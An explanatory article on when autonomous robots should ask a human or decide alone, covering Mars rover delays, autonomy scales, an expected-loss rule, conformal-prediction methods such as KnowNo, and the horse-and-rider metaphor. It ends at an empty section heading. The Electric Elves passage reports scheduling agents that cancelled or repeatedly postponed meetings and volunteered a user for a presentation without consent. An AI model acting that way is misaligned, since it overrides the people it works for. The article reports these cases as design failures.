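# Letting autonomous robots decide without asking a human each time

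## Why a robot cannot always ask, and what it means to let it decide

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and works out its own movements toward an objective. Mars rovers, driverless taxis, delivery robots and some robotic arms for disabled people all fit this description to some degree. People still choose the objective and set limits, and in most systems someone is available to answer the robot's questions. Designers have to decide which questions the robot may answer itself and which it must put to a human first.

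In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and pursue objectives in it without direct outside guidance, especially from human operators. Describing what people permit a robot to do requires separate terms. Decision authority is the right to settle a given question without anyone's approval. Delegation means giving a robot decision authority over stated questions, within stated limits, while a human keeps the rest. In consultation, the robot instead puts the question to a human and waits for the answer before it acts. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues add in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that only people decide how to delegate authority to a machine and answer for the consequences.

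### Coping alone and being left alone

*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes two ideas that everyday talk of autonomy confuses: self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is the ability to cope without help, and it always depends on the task and the place. For example, a robot may be able to find its own way around, but only in an office. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which for a robot usually means that no human intervenes while it works.

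A robot can have a lot of freedom and little ability, or the reverse. Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two against each other. They call it over-trust when a machine has wide freedom and poor abilities, and under-reliance when a capable machine has little freedom. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much. The label implies criticism, which may be unfair when nobody can repair the vehicle. A machine with little freedom and little ability is a burden to its operators. Even a capable machine with wide freedom poses a problem, because the people who work beside it may not know what it is doing or why.

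An engineer can improve a robot's abilities without delegating any decisions to it. Delegation is a second step, and someone has to decide how much to delegate.

### Goal, plan and movement

A designer can choose separately how much of each part of a task to let a robot decide. A robot that fetches a drink, for example, must decide at least three things: what to fetch (the goal), which steps to take in which order (the plan), and how to move its wheels, arm and gripper (the movement).

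*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen where people direct robots with an eye tracker and with EEG, a recording of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. The system has three settings, and the user chooses the goal in all of them. In the first, the user steers the robot and picks out objects by eye, then triggers each action by EEG. This is close to teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. In the second, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself, but the user still picks the objects and commands the actions. The robot therefore decides part of the movement but none of the plan. In the third, the user only selects a food or drink, and the robot does the rest.

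NASA divides decisions differently for Perseverance, its current Mars rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 m and 246 m along routes that an AI model had planned on Earth. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude analyzed orbital images and slope data to produce the waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners normally do this. The mission's engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The model therefore drafted the plan but did not have the authority to approve it. Between waypoints, the rover chose its own path. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a reconstruction that planners use to see why the rover chose one path over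 the others it had considered.

The Mars arrangement is a form of supervised autonomy, in which a human gives tasks and watches while the robot works out and carries out the movements. In shared control, human and robot influence the same movement at once, as when a person steers a robotic arm while software steadies its reach. In adjustable autonomy, decision authority can move between human and robot during a task, and Johnson and colleagues note that either side may start the change.

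### Three ways a question goes unanswered

Keeping all the authority and having the robot ask would be simpler. On Mars, distance rules this out. The planet is on average about 225 million km from Earth, and radio travels at roughly 300,000 km per second:

225,000,000 ÷ 300,000 = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes each way.

The round-trip delay, from sending a question to receiving the answer, is then 25 minutes, even if somebody on Earth replies instantly. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) gives 120 m an hour as the top speed Perseverance might reach. In 25 minutes, at that speed, it would cover

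120 × 25/60 = 50 m.

A rover that kept driving while it waited for advice about a rock would be 50 m past the rock when the advice arrived. A rover that stopped to ask every 10 m would drive for five minutes and then wait for twenty-five, which would cut its average speed to 20 m an hour. These figures assume that Mars is at its average distance from Earth, and the delay is longer when Mars is farther away. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the one-way signal time as about twenty minutes, which corresponds to a distance of some 360 million km. At that distance, a rover that kept driving would travel 80 m before an answer arrived.

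The Moon is a far easier case. It is about 384,000 km away, so a radio signal takes some 2.6 seconds to get there and back, and a rover at Perseverance's top speed would move less than 9 cm in that time. Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rovers across the Moon from Earth in the early 1970s, successfully, though awkwardly. The risk depends on how much can change during the delay. A car at 50 km an hour covers about 36 m in 2.6 seconds, so a delay that is manageable for a slow lunar rover would be dangerous on a city street.

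A Mars rover normally waits much longer for instructions than the 25-minute radio delay. The team has to study the images, agree on a route, fit the drive in with the day's science, and check and approve the commands before sending them. The rover carries them out the following day. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so the radio delay makes up less than 2 percent of the cycle. Most of the rest is human work and waiting for the next working day on Mars. A question that comes up mid-drive usually has to wait for the next plan, unless the rover can settle it alone.

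Sometimes no answer comes. Rock, tunnels and seawater block radio, and a rotating planet carries a rover out of sight of Earth. About every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and NASA holds back commands to its spacecraft there for around two weeks. Unlike a long delay, a lost link leaves the robot unable to tell whether an answer is late or will never come, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do. They usually give it a fallback state, which it enters when it can neither continue safely nor get an answer. For a rover this can be as simple as stopping, but an aircraft in flight has no fallback that simple.

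The remaining obstacle is that a person may be unable to answer all the time, even from a metre away with a perfect connection. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts a teleoperated robot, which needs a person for the entire task, with a delivery robot, which can take orders at intervals and work unattended between them. If each robot needs one minute of help in every ten, one person can serve at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help in the same minute. The limit can be physical for users of the kitchen system, who command the robot by gaze and brain signals. Every instruction takes them effort and time, so a robot that asked about each grasp would give them back much of the work it was meant to remove.

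Weighing the disruption of asking a person against the risk of a wrong guess is a separate calculation. But a robot that acts without a person's answer needs some other way to choose its next action.

### Why a script is not enough

A robot that cannot ask a human could instead follow instructions that somebody wrote in advance, as factory robots do. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robotic welder, which adjusts its motors using feedback but works in a space that engineers designed to prevent surprises. Gammelli and colleagues call this automation and reserve the term autonomy for machines that make active decisions while assuming less about their surroundings.

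Those assumptions fail outside the factory. An unstructured environment is a place whose objects, layout and events were not fixed or fully known when the robot was programmed. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) illustrates the difference with two ways to instruct a robot. One is a script, such as "forward 1 m, turn left, forward 1 m", and the other is just "navigate to goal". A robot following the script will drive into a box left in its way. If its wheels slip, it will turn left too early and start every later step from the wrong place.

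The programmer could add a branch for the box and another for the slippery floor, but the number of branches needed grows quickly. Twenty features of a room that can each be in one of two states, such as a door being open or shut, give more than a million combinations, and a crater rim has many more than twenty features.

Autonomous robots run a loop, which Gammelli and colleagues call see-think-act, instead of following a script. First the robot collects raw data from its cameras, laser scanners and motors and works out what is nearby and where. Next it combines these readings over time to estimate its own position and surroundings, and uses that estimate to choose what to do. It then turns the choice into a path and the path into motor commands, using feedback to correct small errors as it moves. Moving changes the sensor readings, so the robot can compare the new readings with the readings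 predicted from its plan. If they differ, it revises the plan and repeats the loop. Perseverance, for example, takes pictures as it drives and compares them to check whether it moved as far as it should have.

In practice the parts of the loop run side by side at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, object detection processes about 30 camera frames a second and the 3D map updates about twice a second. The planner produces around 10 new trajectories a second, and the flight controller adjusts the motors some 200 times a second. (Newer systems that learn the whole route from sensor to motor blur these stages, though the same jobs still need doing.)

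These rates limit where a human can take part. A person who takes two seconds to answer would delay twenty planner updates on that drone. A human can reasonably choose the drone's destination or approve its route, but can't approve each motor correction. Designers therefore usually hand over movement first of the three layers and the goal last.

### Ten levels, and what one number leaves out

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale for measuring how much people hand over to a machine, in work on undersea vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, the human does everything. At the highest, as *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises it, the machine makes all the decisions. The middle levels are the most relevant to designing how a robot consults people. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies a later version of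 the scale, describes level 4 as a robot proposing an option, which the human can reject. At level 5, the robot carries out its proposal if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time.

When a dead link keeps the human from replying, a level 5 robot stands still, but a level 6 robot acts. Signal delay can also prevent a timely reply. If a rover at Mars's average distance from Earth allowed ten minutes for a veto, the time would run out before its announcement reached Earth. The rover would have full authority in practice, even though the human formally had a veto.

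Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, built a ten-point scale specifically for robots, running from manual operation through teleoperation to full autonomy. Each point assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both. Their earlier, longer report, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, emphasizes what a robot should do, and to what extent, rather than what it can do. They want designers to consider the task and its surroundings, including how serious an error would be, before choosing a level.

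The main objection to all such scales is that they use one number for several different things. Perseverance, for example, decides almost nothing about its goals but a great deal about the path its wheels take, and an average would describe neither accurately. Bradshaw and colleagues report that a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged the department to stop debating definitions of levels. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and that each can be divided differently between human and computer at any given moment. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels cannot always be ranked, since it may be unclear which of two actions is more autonomous.

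Kim and colleagues found the same problem in the research literature. They reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction and found that only 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. Of those, 178 used it to mean the absence of a human operator. Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms of autonomy, and a robot that wanders at random shows why the distinction is useful. It is highly autonomous by the usual definition because no human controls it, but it has no goal. They also cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. They suggest that the results differ because the first study seems to have varied how much a human intervened, and the second how capable the robot's thinking appeared. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally.

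Despite this objection, the scales still have some use. The version in the agricultural review splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allows a different level for each. Applied to one question at a time, the levels are a handy shorthand for who must approve what, but they mislead when somebody applies a single level to a whole machine. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends a fuller description for medical robots, with separate entries for what the robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

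### The human who has stopped watching

These scales mostly leave out what happens to the person as the robot takes over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who do less of the work tend to have less attention to spare for the hard moments. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part, while the operator loses practice. Bainbridge also found it ironic that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. People are bad at this kind of monitoring because their attention fades when almost nothing happens, however motivated they are.

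Somebody who has not been following a task does not know its current state, and so is slow to notice a failure and slow or clumsy in taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) argues that automation adds new monitoring tasks to operators' work, although military buyers often expect it to save staff and training.

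A robot that asks constantly uses up the human attention that delegation was supposed to save, but one that asks once a week reaches somebody who has not thought about it for days. Its question is also probably about a situation the designers could not handle. A bare "left or right?" is then close to useless, because the person needs to know where the robot is, what it has tried and why it stopped. The fallback state has to keep the robot safe for as long as it takes them to find out.

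## When a robot should ask and when it should decide

Asking a human takes up the person's time and holds up the robot, while acting without an answer risks an error the person would have prevented. If designers can express both in the same unit, they can compare the expected losses. In a simplified form, a robot should ask if

p_R × L > c + kT + p_H × L

Here p_R is the chance that the robot chooses wrongly by itself, p_H is the chance that the human's answer is wrong, and L is the loss from an error. The loss from interrupting the person is c, the loss per unit of waiting is k, and the wait lasts T. The left side is the expected loss from acting and the right side is the expected loss from asking.

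*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) credits Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) with the rule that a machine should hand over a decision when doing so has the higher expected utility. The paper also describes simpler rules that use only part of this comparison. A machine that hands over whenever it is uncertain uses only p_R, so it will ask about hard choices even when they are trivial. One that hands over whenever an error could do serious harm uses only L, so it will ask about dangerous actions even when it performs them almost perfectly.

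### A worked example

Suppose a survey robot reaches a dark patch of ground that may be firm rock or soft sand. The numbers in this example are invented. Getting stuck would lose 1,000 minutes of work (L = 1,000). The robot misjudges such ground 10 percent of the time (p_R = 0.10), and an engineer viewing the same pictures does so 2 percent of the time (p_H = 0.02). Interrupting the engineer loses 5 minutes of work (c = 5), and each minute of waiting loses another minute (k = 1).

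| Wait (T) | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100 | 5 + 0.03 + 20 ≈ 25 | Ask |
| 25 minutes | 100 | 5 + 25 + 20 = 50 | Ask |
| 1 day (1,440 minutes) | 100 | 5 + 1,440 + 20 = 1,465 | Act |

The better choice changes at a wait of 75 minutes, where both choices come to 100. With a one-day wait, the robot should drive on even if it is certain to get stuck, because freeing it takes less than a day.

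The flip point depends heavily on L. If getting stuck delayed the robot by only 300 minutes, the flip point would be 19 minutes, and the robot should no longer ask when the wait is 25. If the robot would be stuck in the sand for two weeks, or about 20,000 minutes, asking would be better even with a one-day wait, at 1,845 minutes against 2,000. So a slow reply doesn't by itself justify letting a robot decide. The team also has to know how bad the error would be and whether anyone could undo it.

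The formula assumes that the robot can wait safely, which is true of a parked rover but not of an aircraft. It also treats p_H as fixed, although someone who has stopped following the task will probably answer less reliably, and if p_H rises as high as p_R there is no reason to ask. For questions about what a person wants, p_H is close to zero, which is a good reason to leave goals with people even when a robot moves better than they could steer it. The cost c is hard to measure because it includes annoyance as well as lost time, and users of assistive robots often dislike interruptions.

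### Asking with a time limit

The formula also assumes that the robot knows how long the answer will take, but people reply at unpredictable times or not at all. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe ran into this problem with office software called Electric Elves at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Like a robot, Friday had to choose between asking and deciding. It often had to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time, and the user knew better but might not answer.

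An early version learned from each user's past choices when to decide and when to hand the decision over. After handing over, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply that never came. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. As Scerri and colleagues report, this led to some dramatic failures:

- An agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
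- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- An agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its learned rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the limit ran out.

The time limit returned control to the agent whether or not the agent was fit to decide. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. In the strategy written H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if no answer comes. A strategy can also include an action, written D, that gains time by changing the arrangements with others. In HDA, for example, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if it gets no answer, and finally decides for itself. A robot could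 similarly gain time by backing onto firm ground or starting another job.

To compare strategies, the agent multiplies the value of getting a decision at each moment by the chance of getting it then, and adds up the results. For a strategy of asking, waiting until time T and then acting, the expected utility is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) describes how likely a reply is at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the harm from waiting until then. The agent should take back control once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain in decision quality from the human's answer.

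Each minute the survey robot waits does the same amount of harm. If the chance of a reply in the next minute also stays constant, Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. After an hour of silence, it can expect the same further wait as at the start, and it can't recover the lost hour. A time limit helps if each extra minute does more harm than the last, as it does with a roomful of people, or if a reply becomes less likely as time passes. Silence on a radio link often suggests that the link has failed, so most robots in the field probably need a limit.

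The right strategy also changes with the situation. Users replied in five minutes on average at their desks, but took about an hour on a handheld device. For an active participant in a small meeting who was in the office, the model gave a utility of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, 41.9 if it asked and later decided itself, and −277 if it asked and waited forever. For a passive participant in a large meeting who was away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both scored 14.6. Postponing could also make things worse, since the delay itself lowers utility and achieves little if the person was about to answer anyway or was never going to.

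Ten users in the research group relied on the new version between June and December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings moved, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four errors happened again. They were assessing a system that they and their colleagues used, and they had no comparison group, but the assessment covers months of ordinary work. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

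Users could also overrule the calculation in advance. For example, they could forbid an agent to act alone in the five minutes before a meeting or to move anything to lunchtime. The agent then looked for the best remaining strategy.

### How long a robot can do without attention

When one person looks after several robots, a question from one robot takes attention away from the others. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, describe the effect with a neglect curve, which plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. The curve for a teleoperated robot starts high and drops almost vertically once the operator looks away. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat, but lower than the teleoperated robot's peak. The curve for a robot that follows waypoints lies in between, falling as its instructions go out of date.

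Neglect tolerance is the length of time a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. An operator who gives each of ten robots one minute in every ten relies on a tolerance of about nine minutes. Crandall and Goodrich treat neglect as a voluntary form of signal delay, because an operator who turns from robot A to robot B delays the link with A. A robot built to cope with a slow radio link should therefore also suit an operator looking after many robots.

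They built a system for small wheeled robots on this principle. The operator could steer with a joystick, place goals and no-go markers on a map, or let a robot wander. In each mode the robot combined the operator's suggestion with its sonar readings, and it rejected any direction that would soon take it outside the area its sonar showed to be clear. The operator chose the mode, whereas Friday worked out for itself when to hand over.

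Crandall and Goodrich sketched the neglect curve rather than measuring it, so a designer can't use it to find where a particular robot's performance drops. It does show what the ask-or-act formula leaves out when it treats each question separately. For a robot working from old instructions, p_R rises over time. With several robots, c includes whatever goes wrong with the others while the operator is busy, and it climbs steeply when many of them ask at once, as driverless taxis have done with their remote advisers. Crandall and Goodrich also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that robots with more autonomy can handle a narrower range of tasks. A designer can therefore lengthen a robot's neglect tolerance by giving it less varied work.

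### Learning limits from a supervisor's answers

Designers rarely know p_R before a robot starts work. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the robot learns where it needs help from how people respond to it. The system has four levels of autonomy. At level 0, a human performs the action. At level 1, the robot must get approval before it acts. At level 2, it acts while someone stands ready to intervene. At level 3, it acts without supervision.

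The robot uses each approval, refusal or intervention to estimate how a person will respond to each action in each kind of situation. It then picks the combination of action and level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, including the burden on the human. It begins with a list of the levels it may use in each situation, and it needs a person's permission to try a level outside that list. Basich and colleagues recommend a stricter initial list where failure would have serious consequences.

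Researchers tested the method on a simulated robot delivering packages across a campus. It had to cross roads and get through colored doors, and the meaning of the colors changed from building to building. On the first delivery, the robot sought approval for 45.8 percent of its actions. By the 150th delivery on the same route, it sought none. It performed 87.5 percent of the actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5 percent to a human, having used the earlier approval requests to learn which actions belonged in each group. The robot needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach nearly the best level of autonomy everywhere on that route. With random routes across the campus, it needed about 375, over about 450 deliveries.

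A second simulation shows that a robot sometimes has to ask early. A self-driving car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It can stop and request approval before it pulls out, but stopping in the oncoming lane is dangerous, so Basich and colleagues removed that option there and allowed the car to continue only under supervision or with a human driving.

The robot in these tests learns what its supervisor will allow, which may differ from what it can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot is only as competent as its supervisor believes it to be. A supervisor who underrates the robot will keep it asking forever, and one who overrates it could presumably teach it to act alone where it shouldn't. The method also depends on the robot noticing whatever the supervisor notices. In their example, a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and it cannot tell them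 apart. The supervisor's sensible approvals then look random to the robot, so it ends up asking more than it needs to.

### Conformal prediction for robots run by language models

A delivery robot can collect hundreds of answers about the same few doors, but a household robot that takes spoken orders may never hear the same order twice in the same room. Many such robots now use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to turn an order into steps. The model scores each possible answer, but the score is a poor guide to p_R because a wrong answer can get a high score.

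Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by applying conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. They call their system KnowNo. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles the order in four steps:

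1. The language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software keeps every option whose score passes a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

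Calibration sets the threshold using example situations in which a person has already marked the right answer. For each example, the software computes 1 minus the score that the model gave the right answer. With 400 examples and a target of 85 percent, it takes the value in position 0.85 × 401, rounded up, which is the 341st smallest. Suppose that value is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain, so the robot asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot puts it in the microwave.

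The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its own value is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions in the sorted list. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent, and in those cases the right answer is in the set. In general,

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate that the user will accept. Ren and colleagues also tighten the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky batch of examples. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

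The planner can meet its target even when the model's scores are inaccurate. A worse model produces larger sets of options, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased against the options labelled A and B, the planner still met its 85 percent target but needed help in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent.

Ren and colleagues need further assumptions to turn this into a guarantee about finished tasks. The new situations must come from the same distribution as the examples, the text given to the model must describe the scene correctly, the person must answer faithfully, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. The last assumption did not hold in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time, above its 85 percent target, but completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

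They also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. Over 50 trials with a target success rate of 75 percent, the arm completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92 percent of the trials. They had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a high rate was expected. Still, an owner might prefer sorting the food by hand to answering a question on nearly every job.

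The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could meet its target while being right almost always on easy orders and half the time on hard ones. And the rule for asking doesn't depend on c, k, T or L. Given the same doubt about its options, the robot makes the same choice whether a reply takes two seconds or a day, and whether a mistake would spoil a snack or start a fire. A designer has to allow for all of this when choosing ε.

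### Fewer questions, and better ones

Later work has tried to cut the number of questions without losing the guarantee. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) build the calibration into the model's training and penalize the model when the set contains a rival answer as well as the right one. They tested a small language model on fetch-and-carry tasks in a simulated grid world, with a 95 percent target. Before training, the model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7 percent of steps, and their method reduced it to 9.7 percent. The share of missions completed without any question was 41.2 percent with ordinary training and 49.8 percent with their method, and 98.7 percent of the plans were correct under both. With the target lowered to 85 percent, the model trained with their method asked for help at only 1 percent of steps.

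Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. A model that handles both images and text then judges which results match the order, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains after calibration, the arm performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls and learns from the correction. The arm needs both kinds of request because clarifying the order doesn't help when it is unable to do the task, such as fitting a peg into a hole.

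On a task of putting a cup in the correct bin, people had to intervene in 6 percent of the arm's steps with the new method, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the arm asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. On a harder insertion task, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent. These comparisons somewhat favor the new method, because Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as one step of intervention, however long the person takes to answer. They also found that telling the model to reason step by step before judging made it classify almost everything as ambiguous, with question rates near 100 percent in some tests.

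These changes have left KnowNo's basic rule in place. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* still presents the size of the prediction set as the statistical alternative to an uncalibrated confidence threshold.

### When the situation is new

Yuan and colleagues drew their 40 test cases from the same distribution as their 80 calibration cases. A robot at work has no assurance that new cases will come from the same distribution as its calibration cases, and it most needs to know its chance of error in situations that nobody collected examples of. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together makes no statistical difference. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that this condition is hard to verify and often fails in practice.

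*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* gives a bound on the damage. In that 2025 work, the permitted error rate grows from ε to

ε + N/(N+1) × (2d − d²)

where N is the number of calibration examples and d measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With 400 examples, a target of 90 percent and a shift of only d = 0.1, the guarantee falls to about 71 percent. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be smaller. But a designer needs some idea of d to use the bound, and d is hard to estimate for a place the robot has never been.

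Measured results vary widely. Wang and colleagues calibrated their model on keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It got 98.1 percent of the plans right while asking for help at 6 percent of steps. But the tasks were of the same four types, so they may have been about as easy for the model as before. The guarantee depends on how often and how badly the model errs, and new objects don't necessarily change either.

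Other tests went much worse. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) examined physical equipment controlled by learned software. Standard conformal prediction and a version designed to tolerate some shift in the data both missed a 90 percent target in nearly all cases. In one case study, the standard method reached 92 percent on familiar data, while the shift-tolerant version reached 41 percent. Even the familiar data had shifted more than that version allowed.

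*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a robot can solve this problem by detecting that its surroundings have changed and asking more often from then on. The paper used tabular data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its figures don't carry over directly to robots. On held-out data from before the shift, the prediction sets contained the right answer close to 90 percent of the time. After the shift, the figure ranged from 12 to 100 percent depending on the task. Standard detectors reported a shift in every task, but couldn't distinguish the tasks where the method had failed from those where it still worked. A method that adjusts its threshold as it goes restored the overall rate but made the sets much less informative, and for a robot, larger sets would mean asking about nearly everything.

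With a 25-minute wait, the survey robot should ask whenever p_R is above 5 percent, but its estimate of p_R can be wrong. Suppose it meets a kind of ground it has never seen and estimates its chance of error at 3 percent when the true chance is 30 percent. It drives on, with an expected loss of 300 minutes instead of the 50 it would have had by asking. If it estimates 30 percent when the true chance is 3, it asks needlessly, and its expected loss is 50 minutes instead of 30. Overconfidence therefore adds 250 minutes to the expected loss, more than ten times the 20 minutes added by the opposite mistake. It is also harder to notice, because a robot that doesn't ask gives nobody a reason to check its decision.

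When replies are reasonably quick, designers have good reason to make a robot ask in unfamiliar conditions whatever its own estimate of p_R, much as Friday's users could forbid it to act alone. With a one-day wait, the survey robot would lose about 1,435 minutes to each needless question under the same policy. The designers then have to do more beforehand, by testing the robot on a wider range of ground and keeping it away from places where a mistake would be permanent.

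## Horse and rider, guide dog and handler as models of divided authority

The survey robot could only ask or drive on, but a ridden horse has choices in between, such as slowing down, or leaning toward the path it prefers and feeling whether the rider objects. People have shared control of movement with horses for thousands of years, and guide dogs have led blind handlers through traffic for about a century. Several research groups have studied these partnerships as models for dividing authority between a person and a machine.

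### The cyclist and the mounted policeman

The best-known attempt at such a model came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, wanted a familiar image that would help people understand automated vehicles, as the desktop had helped them guess how to handle files on a personal computer. Airline pilots had no such help, and because manufacturers had added automation to cockpits one device at a time, pilots often couldn't tell what the aircraft was doing or why.

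The image starts with a cyclist in a crowded park who is late for an appointment. She doesn't know the way and can't read a map while steering around trees and people, so she keeps stopping. Then she notices a policeman on horseback moving quickly through the same crowd. His attention is constantly on other things, but the horse avoids the trees and people by itself. The policeman still decides where to go. He has handed over most of the movement to the horse and can take it back by shortening the reins.

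Loose rein and tight rein are two ends of a scale. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own path while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider directs it closely. Flemisch and colleagues left open whether a vehicle should have two distinct modes or a continuous range between them. They also left open whether human and machine should ever contribute equally, or whether one should always have more control.

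The rider directs the horse with reins, legs and shifts of weight, and through the same contact feels where the horse is about to go. (The H stands for horse, and secondarily for haptic, which means relating to touch.) A rider who is reading a map still has a rough idea of what the horse is doing. This partly answers Bainbridge's worry about operators who lose track of a task, because the rider keeps receiving information after he or she stops steering. The horse can also tell from slack reins that the rider is probably busy.

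Flemisch and colleagues drew two rules for vehicles from the horse and rider. A vehicle that is unsure where to go should become more cautious, as a horse slows down, and let the person feel where it is trying to go. A vehicle that nobody is directing should enter a fallback state and seek safety, for example by stopping. The first rule adds to the ask-or-act formula because slowing down reduces the harm a wrong choice can do and leaves more time for an answer. Friday, the office agent, similarly gained time by postponing a meeting.

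Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in comparing a vehicle to a horse. Riding takes substantial training, and horses need watching even on routine outings. A horse that senses uncertainty in its rider may follow its own lead, especially in danger. They wanted a vehicle that behaves like a good, well-trained horse, without the temperament of some real ones. They thought it premature to expect engineers to build anything as intelligent as a horse, and warned that a vehicle below some minimum of ability and reliability might "go lame" or buck. They also said they were not proposing a vehicle that routinely works without a human operator, which excludes robots such as a Mars rover.

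### H-mode in aircraft

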